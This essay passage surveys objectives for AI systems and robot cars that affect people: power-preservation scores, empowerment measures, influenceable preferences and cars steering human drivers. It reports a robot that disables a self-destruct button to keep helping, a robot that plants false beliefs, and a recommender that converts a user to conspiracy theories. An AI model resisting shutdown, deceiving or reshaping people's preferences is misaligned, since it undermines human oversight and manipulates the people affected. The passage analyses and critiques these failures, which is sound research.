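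The robot combines several people's power into one score, −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), where I is each person's power in bits and a larger ξ gives more protection to those with the least power. With ξ at 1, two people with 2 bits each score 1. Moving one bit from one person to the other lowers the score to 0.68, so the robot has a reason not to help one person at another's expense. It favours actions that keep this score high over the long term.

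Heitzig and Potham derive several behaviours from this objective in simple cases. If a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, a robot that obeys at once gives them a discounted 0.89 chance of getting what they meant. Asking for confirmation once raises the figure to 0.96, but asking twice gives slightly less than that because the person may also make a mistake when confirming. The robot also makes binding commitments, since people can plan better when they know what it will do.

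Some of this behaviour is less welcome. The robot usually lets people pause it but disables a button that would destroy it, because destruction would permanently remove its help. It may also give people false beliefs about one another if the truth would lead them to coordinate badly. The objective alone doesn't rule out such deception, so Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for it.

A measure of a person's power has to refer to their goals. An older measure, also called empowerment, counts how much a person's actions can affect the world, whether or not the effects matter to them. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) show how this can fail in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. Suppose a panel has seven switches that have nothing to do with any of the person's four possible goals. Flipping one switch or none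 at each of three steps can produce 8³ = 512 different histories, or 9 bits of influence. Controls that let the person reach any of the four goals score only 3.7 bits, so an assistant that maximised influence would give the person the useless switches instead.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that high goal-attaining power guarantees that the person's goal affects what happens, whereas high influence doesn't. They don't claim that any of these measures is a safe objective by itself. A robot that protects people's power could still be quite rude. For example, a driver who has to brake for a merging car can still reach every exit a few seconds later, so the power measure would barely change, but the courtesy term would penalize the inconvenience.

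### When the robot changes what people want

The courtesy term assumes that the driver's preferences stay the same. Suppose that after months of following robot cars at 24.4 metres per second, the driver comes to prefer 26 instead of 30. They now settle at 25.2. The table gives the driver's utility for the original drive and the new one, under each set of preferences.

| Drive | Judged by the old preference for 30 | Judged by the new preference for 26 |
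|---|---|---|
| Robot at 28, driver at 29 | −2 | −10 |
| Robot at 24.4, driver at 25.2 | −23.7 | −1.3 |

If the robot uses the driver's current preferences each time, the driver's utility has risen from −2 to −1.3, and the courtesy charge, measured against the original drive, is zero. But the driver is much worse off by the old preferences. We can't tell from these numbers which judgement to trust, because the driver may have learned that slower driving is safer and more relaxing, or may have just given up.

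*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models this problem by letting an AI system's actions change θ_H as well as the state of the world. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first showing, which gives a reward of −100, but it makes him like them, and each later showing gives a reward of 100. A system that maximizes Bob's total reward, judging each step by his preferences at the time, will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead.

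Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each. Six of them differ mainly in whose preferences count:

| Preferences that count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The system makes the person easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person's at the start | The system holds the person to views they might have outgrown |
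| Those the person would have had without the system | The system can't help them to improve on those |
| One set that the designers choose | The designers may choose badly |
| Every set the person could come to have | The system acts only if all of them prefer it to inaction, so it may do nothing |

A system that plans by a person's starting preferences gains nothing by changing how it will be judged, but it can still make the person miserable. The philosopher Derek Parfit described someone whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A system that served his starting preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there despite his misery.

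Of the other two objectives, one forbids the system to change the person's preferences at all, and the other lets it consider only the next step. The first often leaves the system no option but to do nothing. Planning one step ahead prevents slow campaigns like Bob's conversion, but it can encourage other kinds of influence. Clickbait attracts clicks immediately but loses people's trust later, and YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid it. Robot cars plan only seconds ahead, so they have no reason to try to change a driver's character or to avoid changing it, even if, as Sagheb and colleagues warn, repeatedly merging in front of people makes them more aggressive.

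Carroll and colleagues measure influence by comparing a person's preferences with what they would have become if the system had done nothing. For a robot car, "nothing" might mean staying off the road, stopping, or carrying on at the same speed. The courtesy term had the same difficulty with its baselines.

Some changes in preference are good. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, point out that schools deliberately shape children's sense of fairness and that public health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking. They argue that a system's influence should leave people with preferences that are coherent, well informed, endorsed on reflection, and not produced by manipulation. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) holds that whether an AI system should follow a changed preference depends on what caused the change. A robot that sees only the driver's speed can't tell whether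 the driver was persuaded or worn down, so it would probably have to ask.

### Is it right to plan these effects?

One argument for planned influence is that robots can't avoid affecting people, since even a car that always yields changes how other people drive. Carroll and colleagues add that leaving these effects out of the model doesn't prevent them. These points are a good reason to predict a robot's effects on people, but they don't show that the robot should choose whichever effects benefit it most.

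A robot's influence can also help the person, as in the handover study, but only if the robot's formula for comfort suits them. Influence could plausibly make driving safer too, since a car that makes its intentions clear may prevent a late, hard stop, but the simulator studies in which a car changed how people drove didn't test this.

In traffic, a robot's influence on people can benefit everyone. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues, 2018) notes that driverless cars can follow one another closely, so a road holds more vehicles when they travel in groups. In simulation, the cars got human drivers to change lanes or open gaps so that these groups could form. The paper says that the car's objective can "manipulate" the human driver's actions.

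Lazar and colleagues prove that the best arrangement of human-driven and driverless cars can at most double a road's capacity compared with the worst mix of lanes, but only if cars have no length and driverless cars leave no gap. With cars 5 metres long, normal gaps of 30 metres and short gaps of 10 metres, their formula gives a gain of at most 21%. Much of that comes from sorting the two kinds of car into separate lanes. On a three-lane road, also rearranging the cars within lanes adds at most about 6%. A city could do much of the sorting with signs and a dedicated lane, which drivers can see and vote on, so the case for having cars manoeuvre individual drivers into place is rather weak.

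The main objection to planning effects on people is that the robot treats their decisions as something to steer, and may mislead them to do it. One useful test is whether the influence would still work if the person knew what the robot was doing. A car that commits to holding its course where the road narrows passes this test, because the commitment works only if other drivers know about it. A car that nudges towards a lane just to see who brakes fails it, because a driver who knew the car was only probing would have less reason to brake. Such a probe can still be justified, since finding out that a driver is distracted may protect them, but it needs a reason beyond the car's own progress.

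A robot may also influence people who haven't agreed to it. The owner of a household robot can set limits on how it steers them, but a driver in the lane next to an autonomous car didn't buy the car and can't set such limits. Human drivers also cut people off without their consent, and traffic rules take the place of that consent. But a company can give the same policy to thousands of cars and tune it on all their encounters, so the policy can affect far more people than one driver's habits do. When there is time to ask, asking seems better, and it worked well in the table-turning task.

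It also matters who sets λ. Carroll and colleagues warn that commercial pressure will often conflict with the well-being of a system's users, and other drivers on the road aren't even users. A taxi company earns more when its cars arrive sooner, including empty cars on their way to a fare, so it has little commercial reason to adopt Sun and colleagues' suggestion that empty cars should be especially courteous. A regulator could check how the cars affect other drivers without seeing the company's reward function. It could measure how often those drivers brake hard near the cars and how much time they lose, then compare this with the same roads when the cars aren't there.
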